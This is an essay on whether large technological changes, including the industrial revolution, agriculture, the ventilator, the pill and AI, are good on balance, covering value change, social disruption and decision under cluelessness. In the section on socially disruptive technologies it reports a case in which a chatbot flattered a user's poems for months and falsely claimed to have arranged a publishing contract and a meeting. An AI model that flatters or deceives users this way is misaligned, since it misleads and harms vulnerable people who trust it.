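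- With producers' prices, the share in 1840 is 55.8% × 1.342 ÷ 1.265 ≈ 59%.
- With workers' living costs, the same formula gives 55.8% × 1.163 ÷ 1.265 ≈ 51%.

On Crafts's figures, labour kept its share of national income. Profits rose from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%. Workers' living standards still lagged behind output, because living standards depend on living costs.

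Crafts concludes that the industrial revolution is not a precedent for a technology that makes an economy much more productive at its workers' expense. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830, and steam contributed only about 0.02 percentage points a year from 1800 to 1830. Crafts drew the same conclusion about living standards in his later article on general-purpose technologies. His conclusion weakens predictions that AI will repeat Engels' pause, but it equally weakens the opposite prediction, because we cannot infer from slow technological change how workers would fare if change were fast.

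ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) uses similar evidence to argue that fears for workers rest on bad history. It attributes slow wage growth partly to poor harvests and debt from the Napoleonic Wars, and says there was too little new output for either workers or owners to capture. This fairly answers people who blame machines for low average wages. But if machines had raised output so little by 1830, the period is not evidence that workers benefit quickly from a powerful technology either.

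The verdict also depends on what would have happened without industry. *When Did Growth Begin?* attributes the stagnation of wages to rapid population growth. Crafts estimates that in earlier times, population growth as large as that of 1770 to 1820 would have cut real wages by about 25%. Instead they rose by 11.6%, which left them about 49% higher than they would have been after such a cut (111.6 ÷ 75 ≈ 1.49). The 49% figure is the right measure of the gain only if the population would have grown as fast without industry. That is doubtful, since industry gave people work and may have encouraged them to marry earlier.

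Height is a measure of living standards that doesn't depend on prices, because children who are hungry or often ill grow less. Military records from several industrialising countries suggest that people became shorter even where real wages were rising. The World Economic Forum's *Did the industrial revolution make people shorter?* (2015) gives grounds for doubt, since many of the records cover only volunteers. Suppose half the men in a country are 172 cm tall and half are 166 cm, and at first both groups enlist at the same rate, so recruits average 169 cm. If better jobs then attract the taller men, and only a third as many of them enlist, the average falls to (172 + 3 × 166) ÷ 4 = 167.5 cm, although nobody is shorter.

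The decline in height was probably at least partly real. To explain all of it, selection would have to distort many separate samples, including samples of women, in the same direction. Zimran corrected for selection in *Sample Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States* and still found that Americans born in 1860 were 0.64 inches (1.6 cm) shorter than those born in 1832. The correction did change the trend, so the critics were right that selection was a problem. A person could therefore have been better off in wages but worse off in health.

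An observer's judgment of the machines would have depended heavily on the date. In 1805 the weavers' pay was at its peak, and the mechanization of spinning had suggested that machines created as much work as they destroyed. The economist David Ricardo still held that view in 1819, when he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. By 1821 he had changed his mind and added a chapter on the subject to his main book. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' collapse probably persuaded him, since their real wages had more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

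By 1900, an observer who judged by average wages could have been confident that industrialization was a change for the better. But they could not have accounted for the effects of burning fossil fuels, or for how much deadlier industrial methods would make war within twenty years. The net effect depends partly on how much damage climate change does, which is still unknown.

### Agriculture

Archaeologists judge the health of early farmers mainly from their bones and teeth. *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos, compares skeletons from before and after the adoption of farming in many parts of the world. In most places, signs of infection and poor nutrition became more common.

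Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people took up intensive maize farming around AD 1150, is a much-cited case. Defects in tooth enamel, which form when illness or hunger interrupts a child's growth, then became nearly 50% more common. Signs of anaemia rose fourfold and signs of infection threefold, while estimated life expectancy at birth fell from about 26 years to 19. Jared Diamond used this evidence in 1987 when he called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race".

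James Wood and colleagues challenged such readings in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992). A disease marks bone only if the patient lives long enough for the mark to form, so marks can be a sign of survival. Suppose 100 foragers and 100 farmers catch the same illness as children. Among the foragers, 60 die within days and 40 survive with marked bones. The farmers have stored food, so only 20 die and 80 survive with marks. An archaeologist would find twice as many marked skeletons among the farmers and might conclude that they were sicker, although more of them had recovered.

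Estimates of life expectancy have a different problem, because population growth lowers the average age at death in a cemetery even if nobody's prospects get worse. Suppose half of all people die at birth and half at 50, so life expectancy is 25. If the population isn't growing, the average age at death is also 25. If the number of births grows by 1% a year, there are fewer 50-year-olds for each newborn, and the average falls to about 19. Few ancient populations can have grown by 1% a year for long, but at 0.5% the average still falls to about 22. A drop like the one at Dickson Mounds could therefore reflect higher birth rates, worse health or both.

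Height offers a partial check. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) combined skeletal measurements with ancient DNA from prehistoric Europeans to account for inherited differences in height. After that adjustment, early farmers were about 3.8 cm shorter than earlier foragers. The sample was small, and heights also reflect who survived to adulthood, but the result makes it harder to explain the decline in height by migration alone. Early farmers' health probably suffered in many places, though by less than the raw counts of damaged bones suggest.

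Agriculture also allowed far more people to exist. The world had perhaps 5 million people when farming began and roughly 250 million two thousand years ago. Suppose the average forager's life was worth 10 units of well-being and the average farmer's 6. The average fell by 40%, but the total rose from 50 million units to 1.5 billion. The change would be bad judged by the average and very good judged by the total, and philosophers have not agreed on which standard to use when a change affects how many people exist.

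The first farmers could see that a field fed more people than the same area of woodland, but they could not have measured a slow decline in health over many generations or foreseen cities, writing or science. Ordinary people waited a very long time for most of the benefits. Roots of Progress' *The surrender of the gods, part 1* estimates that a farm worker before industrialisation produced about 1,000 kg of grain or its equivalent a year, barely enough for one family, and that famine was common. Judged by ordinary people's comfort, agriculture may not have become clearly good until the last two centuries, and then only if it deserves some of the credit for industry.

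### The argument from past progress

Optimists infer from history that AI will probably turn out well. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, argues that history is a helpful guide and that technology makes lives better. The evidence for past progress is strong. Before 1800, almost half of all children died before they were fifteen, compared with about one in twenty-five now. People have also feared many new technologies that turned out well.

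The strength of the inference depends on which cases belong in the record. Under the general form of Laplace's rule, if k of n past cases went well, the chance that the next one will go well is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

| Past cases | Number judged good | Chance that the next is good |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen general-purpose technologies | 16 | 17/18 ≈ 94% |
| The agricultural and industrial revolutions | 2 | 3/4 = 75% |
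| The same two, with agriculture judged bad | 1 | 2/4 = 50% |

If AI resembles electricity, optimists can use the longer list of past cases. If it brings a change as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, only those two cases are comparable, and changing the disputed verdict on one of them moves the answer by 25 percentage points. The two cases also aren't independent, since the industrial revolution could not have happened without farming.

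The record also suffers from survivorship bias, because nobody would be left to write the history of a technology that had killed everyone. Suppose the two revolutions had each carried a 30% chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving both would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, yet anyone alive afterwards would see a history without extinction. The record is therefore a poor guide to the risk of extinction. Survivorship bias can also hide lesser harms, since the foragers whom farmers displaced left few traces. It does not cast doubt on the fall in child deaths, which happened in populations that survived.

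A technology can also bring progress over centuries and still harm everyone alive at the start. Acemoglu and Johnson cite Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who judged that, by many estimates, British wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the gains in productivity. A young person who asks whether AI will be good may reasonably want to know about the next forty years. But some important technologies, such as vaccines and clean water, helped people almost at once, perhaps because they improve health directly, while looms and ploughs also changed who held power. AI could both cure diseases and change who controls the economy.

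The optimist's best reply is that societies now handle change better. The University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* reports Crafts's finding that past revolutions changed the mix of jobs without massively reducing employment, and his advice that governments help workers move to new jobs. Rich democracies have unemployment insurance, public education and near-universal suffrage, none of which the weavers had. These are grounds for hope, provided the institutions remain strong. Ricardo wrote in 1821 that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labor". British workers won the vote and the right to bargain while factories needed their labor, and would have had much less leverage otherwise.

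## When technology changes the values used to judge it

Suppose someone could foresee every event of the next hundred years, and saw that by 2126 people will live longer and hardly anyone will choose a career or a partner without advice from an AI system. This forecaster may still be unable to tell whether the change is good. By the forecaster's values, people will have lost their independence. But the people of 2126 may care more about choosing well than about choosing alone, and may pity their ancestors for having had to guess. Bostrom points out that a revolution's eventual judges may not share the values of those who began it, and this therefore applies even to someone with perfect foresight.

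Concepts can change too. Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues, in the *Introduction* to a 2023 book on the ethics of technology, ask whether a humanoid robot is a person or just a machine. The answer to such a question can affect whether a change is good or bad on net, because a net effect is a sum over a specified group of people. A world where AI systems do most of the work and humans live comfortably on the proceeds looks good if the systems are tools, but terrible if they are persons who work without pay or consent. Whether they are persons depends partly on facts, such as whether they can suffer, and partly on what people come to mean by "person".

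### Social disruption

The business scholar Clayton Christensen popularized the term "disruptive technology" in the 1990s. He meant a product that existing customers at first consider worse, but that attracts new buyers and then takes over the market, as small floppy disks did. He denied that Uber had disrupted the taxi business in this sense, because it offered largely the same service.

Hopster (2021), in *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, distinguishes market disruption from social disruption, in which a technology upsets a stable part of society, such as its institutions, norms, concepts or values. Floppy disks transformed an industry but left basic social practices alone. Airliners changed society a great deal, even though manufacturers improved them in small steps. A technology can also be influential without being socially disruptive. Modern cities could not function without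 wastewater treatment, but Hopster doesn't class it as disruptive today because it keeps existing practices going.

He proposes seven criteria for how disruptive a technology is. One current use of AI to test them on is asking chatbots for advice about careers and other life choices. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes an extreme case. A security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts showed a chatbot the poems he wrote in his spare time. Over several months it praised the poems, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan publishing contract, and gave him a place to meet an agent, but nobody came. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation.

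The ratings below are rough judgments about this use of AI in general.

| Criterion | Question | Chatbots as life advisers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Does it affect basic values, concepts or abilities? | High, since it may alter what people regard as making their own decision | Size |
| Range | How many areas of life does it reach? | High, including work, study, health and relationships | Size |
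| Valence | How strongly do people feel about what it affects? | Medium, since some people are alarmed and many find it merely convenient | Strength of feeling |
| Ethical salience | How many serious moral questions does it raise? | High, for instance about who answers for bad advice | Moral importance |
| Uncertainty | How hard is it to foresee the effects and know how to respond? | High | Predictability |
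| Pace | How fast does the change come? | High, since it became common within a few years | Speed |
| Reversibility | How hard is it to undo? | Medium, since people can stop asking but cannot get back years spent on the wrong career | Duration |

Hopster gives the criteria no exact weights, so nobody can add them up into a single score. Depth and range correspond to extremity and breadth, the two components of size that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use. Reversibility is about duration. None of the seven criteria measures direction. By "valence", Hopster means only how intensely people react, so a technology that everyone loved could get the same valence rating as one that everyone hated. He rates the artificial womb high on valence because people are likely to regard its effects on the family as "either very good or very bad".

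### Whether disruption is bad by default

Hopster wrote in 2021 that social disruption is not good or bad by definition. Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026), in *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, add that it is still a burden because it weakens people's "normative orientation", their sense of how they and others ought to behave, and with it their ability to act together. Deepfakes, one of their examples, can illustrate both problems. If any video might be a forgery, a voter may not know whether it is fair to condemn a politician for what one seems to show, and a group of voters will find it harder to agree on a response.

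Anderson and colleagues conclude that socially disruptive technologies are characteristically bad "pro tanto", meaning bad in one respect, though not necessarily overall. The pain of an operation is bad in this sense even if the operation saves the patient's life. They allow that the same technologies may bring significant social and moral progress.

In *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, Nickel (2020) explains why such uncertainty could be a harm. People who don't know their obligations cannot reliably act rightly, and they don't know what to expect of others or when to blame them. He compares the Harm Account, which holds that such moral uncertainty is always harmful, with the Qualified Harm Account, which holds that it does no harm once society is definitely on the way to better norms, or when it is part of careful moral thinking.

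Suppose uncertainty lowers a society's well-being by 2 units a year for twelve years, after which the society settles on better rules that raise it by 5 units a year. Over twenty years, counting all twelve years of uncertainty as harm, the total is −24 + 40 = +16. Now suppose that by the end of the fourth year the better rules were certain to come, though nobody knew it. The Qualified Harm Account counts only the first four years of uncertainty as harm, so the total is −8 + 40 = +32. The change is good on either count, but the harm is 24 units on the first and 8 on the second.

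Nickel doesn't choose between the Harm Account and the Qualified Harm Account, and notes that they often give the same practical advice. People in the middle of a disruption can't tell whether it will end well, so both accounts give them reason to limit the damage. But someone convinced that a technology will turn out well may use the Qualified Harm Account to justify ignoring the people struggling with it now. The Harm Account seems better on this point, because clearer rules for later families don't help a family that must decide now whether to switch off a teenager's ventilator.

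Disruption therefore does some harm, which is a weaker claim than that it is bad by default. If a disruption does 10 units of harm and its other effects are equally likely to be worth 0 or +100, its expected value is −10 + 50 = +40. Someone who knows only that a technology is disruptive knows about that harm but not the value of its other effects.

Lane (2025) argues in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following* that heated and uncomfortable disagreement is a normal part of healthy moral inquiry, as it is of science. In his view, social disruption happens when people lose the shared background of judgment that lets them argue productively. If he is right, fierce public debate about AI is weak evidence of harm. Better evidence would be that people could no longer agree on what counts as a good reason.

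The burden also falls unevenly. Anderson and colleagues stress that some groups may have more of the resources needed to cope. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel report in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* that when home pregnancy tests reached American shops in the late 1970s, many women travelled to another town to buy one because they feared gossip. A woman without a car or a free afternoon had fewer ways to protect her reputation. Ji argues that disadvantaged people are least able to recover when AI misdirects them, because they have less room to experiment and fewer trusted guides. For example, a student with wealthy parents can recover from bad career advice more easily than a security guard can.

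### The ventilator and the definition of death

Nickel and colleagues trace how one machine changed the meaning of a basic concept.

1. In the early 1950s, engineers and doctors developed mechanical ventilators that could keep a patient's heart beating even when the brain showed no activity.
2. Such patients had some signs of life and some of death. In 1955 the neurologist C. Miller Fisher wrote that "we had no language to describe them". Doctors had sworn to do everything they could for the sick, and did not know whether that still applied.
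3. In 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance. He left the definition of death to doctors, and two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his statement about whether doctors could stop treatment.
4. Organ transplants raised the stakes. Surgeons first transplanted a kidney successfully in 1954 and a heart in 1967, and a ventilator could keep a donor's organs usable.
5. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed criteria for "brain death". Most doctors soon accepted them, though critics have complained ever since that the committee cared too much about the supply of organs.

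The rule that surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead stayed the same throughout. What changed was who counted as dead.

Someone in 1950 with perfect foresight would have known that surgeons would one day remove beating hearts from warm bodies. Suppose 1,000 such donors provide organs that save 3,000 people. By the 1950 concept of death, surgeons kill 1,000 patients to save 3,000 others, which most people would have called monstrous. The same operations kill nobody by the present concept, and they still save 3,000 people.

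Whether the later verdict is better depends on why the concept changed. If doctors had learned that a person's life depends on the brain, people in 1968 understood death better than people in 1950 did. If the committee redefined death because surgeons needed organs, it changed the standard to fit the practice. Historians can find evidence for both explanations. Some committee members had studied brain activity for decades, and some wanted criteria that would not hold back transplants.

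### The pill and sexual morality

The contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, made it much easier to have sex without risking pregnancy. Many people then faced questions that their existing morality did not clearly answer. Students and staff at a Californian university discussed whether its health service should provide contraceptives. Doctors argued about whether a drug taken for social reasons was a medical treatment. Many Catholics softened their views, while the Church's leaders continued to oppose contraception even within marriage.

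Different groups had different worries about birth control, which Nickel and colleagues call "differential disruption". Many Black American women distrusted birth control programmes because of a history of white control over Black sexuality going back to slavery, and some also had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children.

In time, privacy and reproductive autonomy largely replaced chastity and fidelity in public discussion of sex. Van de Poel and colleagues add that, once unmarried women could get the pill, the proportion of women studying law and medicine rose sharply and people married later. The pill wasn't the only cause, and birth rates had been falling for decades before it.

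A parent in 1955 who believed in chastity and foresaw all this might have called it a moral collapse, while many of that parent's grandchildren would call it a liberation. They could still agree about how many women became doctors and how many couples had sex before marriage. Some people still defend the old standard, so there is no single set of "later values" to judge by.

The birth control pill probably helped spread the values by which most people now approve of it. This makes their approval weaker evidence that the change was good, since the pill could have spread those values whether or not it was. But their approval is still some evidence, because women who had planned when to have children knew things about that life that nobody in 1955 could have learned from experience, and people on both sides argued about the change in public for years.

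Values can also change without a struggle. Nickel and colleagues imagine a world where people urge chastity one year and celebrate reproductive autonomy the next, with no confusion in between. These people would bear less of the burden that Anderson and colleagues describe, but they would also have less reason to trust their new values, because nobody had tested them. AI advisers could change values in this way. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit uses "drifting" to mean entering a new life through inertia, and Ji argues that chatbots can make drifting feel like a choice.

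### Anticipating changes in values

New technologies can unsettle the norms people need to discuss whether those technologies are desirable, as Swierstra (2013) points out in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*. To address this problem, researchers in the Netherlands devised the techno-moral scenario, a story in which a technology and a society's morals change each other. *Exploring techno-moral change* (Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink, 2009) illustrates the method with an imaginary pill against obesity. *Anticipating the interaction between technology and morality* (Swierstra, Boenink and Stemerding, 2010) applies it to medical experiments on people.

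The method has three main steps. The first is to describe current practices and norms, including how those norms arose. The second is to work out what controversies the technology could cause, using arguments that recur in debates about new technologies, such as "it is unnatural" and the reply that people once said the same about vaccines. The third is to judge how each controversy might plausibly end, and use that ending as the starting point for the next round.

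One scenario for an obesity pill might begin with people who regard slimness as a reward for self-control. Once anyone can be slim, it stops being an achievement, and insurers might start to treat obesity as a refusal of treatment and charge more for it. In another scenario, the pill leads to less blame because people conclude that weight was never a moral matter and stop judging each other for it. Unlike most scenarios that companies write for planning, these include changes in the standards of judgment as well as in events. They can't show how likely either outcome is, and the writers' own values probably affect which outcomes they find plausible.

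In *Axiological Futurism* (2021), Danaher proposes a broader study of how human values could and should change. He complains that people who study the future often expect great technological change but assume that values will stay roughly the same. He aims to map the possible systems of value and the routes between them, without predicting which one people will adopt. He answers the objection that nobody can escape their own moral outlook by arguing that historians can understand beliefs they don't hold.

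A map of possible future values could be endless. Hopster, in *Future value change*, wants to leave out far-fetched possibilities, and Lundgren (2023), in *Two notes on Axiological Futurism*, thinks the field should concentrate on disagreements and on comparing value systems. *Predicting what future people value* rejects some people's view that the attempt should be abandoned because our descendants' values will be either much like ours or impossible to predict. The history of the pill suggests that changes in values are partly predictable. In 1960 a careful observer could have guessed that cheap, reliable contraception would weaken the case for chastity, since fear of pregnancy was one of the main arguments for it, but it would have been much harder to guess what would take chastity's place.

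In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that technology now changes so fast, and in such complex ways, that people can hardly see what a good life will require of them even a few decades ahead. She calls this "technosocial opacity". She recommends cultivating traits such as honesty, courage, humility and flexibility, which should help people live well in futures they cannot foresee. This requires less foresight than Danaher's map, but it depends on those traits still being virtues, and views about virtue can change. For example, many people in 1955 would have listed chastity as a virtue, but fewer would today.

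### Which values should count

Suppose AI advisers improve people's decisions and health but make their decisions less independent. The table shows the size of each effect, in invented units, and the weight people place on it before and after they get used to the advisers.

| Effect | Amount | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of decisions | −10 | 3 | 1 |
| Quality of decisions | +12 | 1 | 3 |
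| Health | +5 | 2 | 2 |

The net effect is −30 + 12 + 10 = −8 by present values and −10 + 36 + 10 = +36 by later values. Health is the only value with the same weight in both periods, so the result is +10 if only values with unchanged weights count.

Present values are the only ones we can use sincerely, since we can't make ourselves care about something merely because our descendants will. But people in 1800 could have said the same, and many of them thought it right that women had no vote. Later values are informed by more experience, but if we always judged by them, a technology that made everyone content with it could never be bad. Using only the values that people hold both before and after the change avoids both problems, but it leaves out most of what people disagree about. In this example, it leaves out independence and the quality of decisions, the two things that AI advisers change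 most.

L. A. Paul raised a similar problem for individuals in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what a person cares about. Having a first child is often both. Someone who dreads parenthood may love it once the child arrives, partly because the child has changed them. They can't settle the choice by imagining how much they would enjoy each life, because they don't know what parenthood would feel like or whether to judge it by their current preferences or the ones they would have as a parent. Paul suggests that people can instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

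Like this person, the members of a society that adopts AI can't fully know what life with the technology will be like, and it may change what they care about. But the comparison fails in at least four ways.

- A parent chooses and then lives with the result. In a society, those who choose and those who live with the result may be different people, and some of those who lose may never have agreed.
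- A parent's values change within one life. A society's values also change because old people die and children grow up with the technology, so many of the later judges never held the earlier values.
- A person can decide on a particular day to have a child. Nobody decides on a particular day that a society will rely on AI, and millions of small decisions may produce that result without anyone having wanted it.
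- A society rarely changes all at once. Some people adopt a technology years before others do, and those who refuse can go on arguing with those who accept.

Social change is slow, which is an advantage because a society can learn from its early adopters in a way that a person with one life cannot. The other three differences make Paul's suggestion hard to apply to a society. Wanting to find out who someone would become is a poor reason to change that person's life, even though it is a good reason to change your own.

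### Stable standards and goods that do not compare

Some standards hardly change. People in almost every society have wanted their children to live and have feared violence and hunger. The fall in child deaths since 1800 was an improvement by the values of 1800 and by ours. If AI caused a war that killed a billion people, or cured most diseases at little cost, observers from nearly any period would agree on whether the change was good or bad.

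This reply works for extreme outcomes, but the standards are less fixed than they look. The ventilator changed the definition of death, so even counting deaths requires choosing a definition. People have long condemned violence, but until 1991 English courts generally held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. Danaher argues more generally that people can stay committed to an abstract value while their idea of what it requires changes. Stable standards also cover only part of life. If we judged only by them, we would favour a world in which people were healthy and safe but had no say in how they were governed, unless some other loss counted against it.

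A stronger view is that some changes have no definite net direction, even for someone who knows all the facts and has settled whose values to use. In *The Ethics of Disruptive Technologies*, Hopster (2022) notes that a disruptive technology may be desirable in some areas of life and undesirable in others. He lists incommensurability, the lack of a common scale for different goods, among the problems this causes.

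An argument associated with the philosopher Joseph Raz supports the idea that some goods can't be compared. It can be applied to two societies, one in which people run their own lives and another in which they live ten years longer but leave most decisions to AI. Many people would judge neither society better. If the two were equal, adding a month of life to the second should make it better than the first, yet most of those people would still judge neither better. So neither society seems better, and they don't seem equal either.

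Critics reply that one of them may be better and we can't tell which. People trade health against freedom, as when they choose to ride a motorcycle, so they must have some way of comparing the two. But rough comparisons don't require an exact exchange rate. Suppose the most anyone can reasonably say is that a unit of independence is worth between half a unit and two units of health. The table applies this range to three changes that each reduce independence by 8 units.

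| Gain in health | Net effect if independence is worth ½ | Net effect if independence is worth 2 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | +16 | +4 | Good |
| +10 | +6 | −6 | None |
| +3 | −1 | −13 | Bad |

On this view, better forecasts could show which row we are heading for. If it is the middle row, they could not show whether the change is good, because that question would have no answer.

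## Rational belief when the direction is unknown

Someone who says that the direction of a change is unknown could mean any of three things.

- Their credence that the change will be good is 50%.
- Their credence is imprecise: the evidence supports only a range, such as 30% to 60%.
- They have no credence about it at all.

These can lead people to different decisions even when they agree on how good or bad each outcome would be. Philosophers came to the question through a puzzle about the consequences of ordinary acts.

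### Lenman's argument

In a 2000 article the philosopher James Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, on the grounds that nobody can foresee most of an act's consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman*, he reasons that many important acts affect which people will exist, and many trivial acts help cause other acts that do. All of these acts have enormous consequences that nobody can trace, so the foreseeable consequences are "a drop in the ocean".

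Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of helping an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and one of them conceives a child that evening. Because of the delay, a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child does is partly a consequence of helping the woman.

Such effects reach more people with each generation, although some earlier philosophers hoped they would fade. They also don't fully cancel out. Suppose that helping the woman is worth 1 unit and has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. On average, the later effects will add up to a total about 80 units from zero, so the chance that helping her turns out for the better is only about 50.4%.

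The expected value of helping the woman is still +1, because each later effect has an expected value of zero. Greaves thinks this answers Lenman. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her leads to one.

Her answer relies on the principle of indifference, under which people should give possibilities equal credence when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and it can give contradictory answers. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen. The chance that the book is red is 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 1/10 if you divide them into red and nine other colours.

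Greaves replies that the principle needs restrictions, though nobody yet knows exactly what they are. She argues that without some version of it, we couldn't draw conclusions from medical trials, because the statistics need a neutral starting point. Elinor Mason similarly argues in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that we can't defend the principle independently, but we need it to reason about what to do. Joanna Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) adds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, so Lenman is too pessimistic.

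### Simple and complex cluelessness

Cluelessness means having no adequate basis for judging which of two acts has the better consequences overall. Greaves calls cases like the old woman's "simple" cluelessness, because the unknown effects are symmetrical. In "complex" cluelessness, people have some reasons to think one act's less foreseeable effects will be much better, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them.

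AI's social effects look complex in this sense. Facial recognition helps governments track their critics, while AI assistants help people use their legal rights. These effects push in opposite directions but aren't symmetric, because there is no equally plausible story in which lacking facial recognition makes it easier for governments to track people. Comparing the two effects requires estimating how many governments will abuse the technology, how many people will use the assistants, and how much each matters. The principle of indifference can't replace those estimates.

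Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes. Greaves points out that complex cluelessness is common. Governments face it when considering war, and individuals face it when choosing a job or deciding whether to have children. Most people make such choices without feeling paralysed, so she leaves open whether cluelessness is as deep a problem as it seems.

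### Three rules for one decision

Suppose a city is deciding whether to give every pupil an AI tutor. Compared with doing nothing, the scheme will gain 100 units with probability p and lose 80 otherwise. Its expected value is 100p − 80(1 − p) = 180p − 80, so it breaks even when p is 80/180, or about 0.44.

If "unknown" means a credence of 0.5, the scheme has an expected value of +10 and the city should go ahead. If the evidence supports only a range from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected value runs from −26 to +28. The table applies three rules to that range and to two narrower ones.

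| Rule | p from 0.3 to 0.6 | p from 0.46 to 0.6 | p from 0.3 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a single probability | Go ahead at 0.45 (+1), refuse at 0.40 (−8) | Go ahead | Refuse |
| Prefer an act only if every probability in the range favours it | Either choice is permissible | Go ahead | Refuse |
| Judge by the worst case | Refuse | Go ahead | Refuse |

The rules disagree only when the range includes probabilities on both sides of 0.44.

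**A single probability.** Orthodox Bayesians think rational people always have precise credences. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, explains complex cluelessness as having a precise but fragile credence. For example, the city might put p at 0.45 but know that a week's research could easily move it to 0.35 or 0.55. Lewis also argues that people make better decisions in practice when they act on their best guess.

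In the forum post *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) objects that it is arbitrary to choose one number from many that fit the evidence equally well. He also thinks Lewis's practical argument is circular, since any measure of "better decisions" already assumes precise probabilities or something equivalent. That objection seems hasty for subjects like elections, where anyone can check the record of forecasters who give precise numbers, but nobody has such a record for the net effect of a technology over centuries.

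Under the maximality rule, a choice is ruled out only if another is better on every probability. The rule permits the city to do either, but it doesn't treat the two choices as equally good. If they were equal, an extra unit of benefit would make the scheme better. Here an extra unit changes the range to −25 to +29, and the city is still free to choose. DiGiovanni makes the same distinction in *Should you go with your best guess?*, where he says that we may have no reason to consider an act good, bad or precisely neutral in expectation. This distinction may explain why such choices make people uncomfortable when a tie does not. Greaves suggests that in these cases there may be no fact about whether an act is permissible.

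A single outlying probability can change what maximality permits. If p is between 0.43 and 0.99, the scheme's expected value runs from −2.6 to +98.2, and the rule still lets the city refuse. If the lower limit were 0.45, the city would have to go ahead. Magnus Vinding objects in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) that there is no sharp boundary between plausible and implausible probabilities, so such a small shift should not matter so much, and he proposes degrees of preference. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by half the sum of their widths. Compared with doing nothing, the scheme scores 1 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.04 on the original range and 47.8 ÷ 50.4 ≈ 0.95 on the wider one. The scores reflect a real difference between the two cases, although vague limits make the scores vague too.

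Under the worst-case rule, the city refuses even when p is between 0.43 and 0.99. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. He adds that the rule can require people to pay to avoid free information.

The city could also have no credence at all, which may seem more modest than having a range. One way to represent this is to allow every probability from 0 to 1, which makes the scheme worth anything from −80 to +100. Maximality and the worst-case rule give the same verdicts as before, but the city can no longer learn from evidence. Suppose a trial gives a result that is ten times as likely if the tutors will help as if they won't. By Bayes' rule, the range from 0.3 to 0.6 becomes 0.81 to 0.94, and all three rules then favour the scheme. The same result leaves a range from 0 to 1 unchanged, because no evidence can move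 a credence of exactly 0 or 1.

Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that a probability range from 0 to 1 blocks learning in some cases and conflicts with obvious comparisons. If one urn contains only green marbles and you know nothing about the contents of another, you should be more confident of drawing green from the first. But the range for the second urn includes certainty of green, so it can't represent that difference. Her objections don't apply to narrower ranges like the city's.

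### Forgone gains and sure losses

Maximality can also permit people to turn down a guaranteed profit. Mogensen discusses an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, given here with slightly different numbers. Your credence that a bill will pass ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and someone offers you two bets, one after the other.

| Bet | If the bill passes | If it fails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
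| First | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 to +$10 |
| Second | +$15 | −$10 | −$5 to +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Maximality lets you decline each bet, so you could decline both and give up a guaranteed $5. Someone who follows the worst-case rule and thinks ahead will take both, because the second bet removes the risk of the first.

A related objection is that a lack of preference can lead to a sure loss. If you have no preference between X and Y, you may swap X for Y. If a dollar is too little to make you prefer Y, you may then swap Y for a version of X that is worth a dollar less. You have then lost a dollar for nothing.

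Defenders of imprecise credences reply that people should assess whole plans. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) use Wlodek Rabinowicz's "wise choice" rule, which excludes a plan if some other workable plan is better. At every probability, keeping X is better than swapping twice, so the rule excludes the double swap. It also excludes declining both bets, since accepting both is better. Under this approach, what you may do now can depend on what you did earlier, even if your prospects from here on are the same. That seems a less serious drawback than having to invent a precise probability, but people who think rational choice depends only on future prospects will disagree.

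### Mogensen's argument about charity

Mogensen applies maximality to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation buys and distributes mosquito nets for about $4.50 each, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the foundation saved a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that someone who wants to do as much good as possible may not have to prefer the nets, although these figures make the choice look easy.

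1. Almost all of the difference in expected value between the two gifts comes from their possible long-term effects.
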